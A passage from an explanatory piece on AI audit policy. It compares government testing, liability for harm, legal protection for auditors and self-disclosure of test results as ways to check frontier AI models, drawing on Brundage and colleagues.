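The burden on small companies is easier to reduce. A law can exempt them, as the Illinois act does, or the government can pay for their audits. An exemption becomes risky if a small company builds a dangerous model, so a test of what the model can do would be a better basis for exemption than revenue alone.

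### Government testing, liability for harm, and disclosure

Government testers do not need developers' fees. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, which makes it much larger than the private evaluators. But a government may be reluctant to fail a domestic company that it wants to succeed or whose products it uses.

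If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, no one would need to agree on every criterion in advance. A developer, or its insurer, would have a reason to look for faults before release. Liability works less well when victims cannot identify the cause. A patient who received the wrong drug could hardly have traced the error to a bad code in a message to the pharmacy. Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

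Auditors could face lawsuits too, perhaps from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. A small audit firm might refuse to examine the riskiest models if one claim could bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, as long as injured people still have someone to sue.

Disclosure is cheaper because the developer publishes its own test results and lets outsiders judge them. But developers can choose flattering measures, as EHR vendors could in their reports on real-world testing. Publishing some of the most useful details would also help thieves or attackers. Brundage and colleagues conclude that disclosure cannot replace expert examination of confidential records.

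Some of the safeguards would be needed even without certification. A court would struggle to decide whether a developer had lied about a model if nobody had kept the tested version, and a government laboratory's results could mislead buyers if the developer later changed the model's filters.
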